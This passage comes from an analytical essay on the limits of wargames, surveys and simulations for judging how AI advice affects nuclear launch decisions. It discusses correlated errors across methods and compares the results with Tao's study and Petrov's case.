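The strongest objection to all the experiments is that their participants' decisions cannot cause a real nuclear attack. Reddie and colleagues acknowledge that consequences in a game matter only as much as the players care about its outcome. Fear of killing millions of people might make a president ignore an AI's advice, or rely on it to avoid sole responsibility. If so, AI advice could have the opposite effect in a real crisis from the one it has in a game, and running more games would not reveal the error.

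Researchers can partly test for this by varying the stakes they control. They might offer some teams a large cash prize, tell others that senior officers will review their decisions, and give the rest no incentive. If the AI had the same effect in all three groups, it would be somewhat more reasonable to expect a similar effect in a real crisis. If the effect shrank as the stakes rose, ordinary games would probably overstate the AI's effect in a real crisis. Both conclusions would be limited because the stakes in a nuclear war are far higher than any these experiments could create.

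Different methods have different flaws. Suppose three methods each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³), so their agreement is strong evidence.

Wargames, surveys and simulations all lack real stakes, so their errors may not be independent. Suppose this shared flaw makes all three wrong 20 percent of the time, and in the remaining cases each is independently wrong 12.5 percent of the time. Each method then has a 30 percent error rate, but all three are wrong together about 20 percent of the time. Adding a fourth game or survey would barely reduce that figure. Researchers should therefore check whether the results agree with at least one source that had real stakes, such as historical crises, combat or incident reports, even if that source has few cases or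 involves older technology.

This standard can already rule out some strong claims, such as the claim that people who receive a machine's warning will almost always defer to it. In Tao's study, most people whose AI had a good record did not launch when it recommended a strike. Petrov doubted his computer when real cities were at stake. Tao's participants faced no real danger, and Petrov is a single, famous case that may be unusual, but neither weakness explains the other result. The standard does not rule out the weaker claim that a machine's advice influences people, since the AI with the good record still made launches more common.
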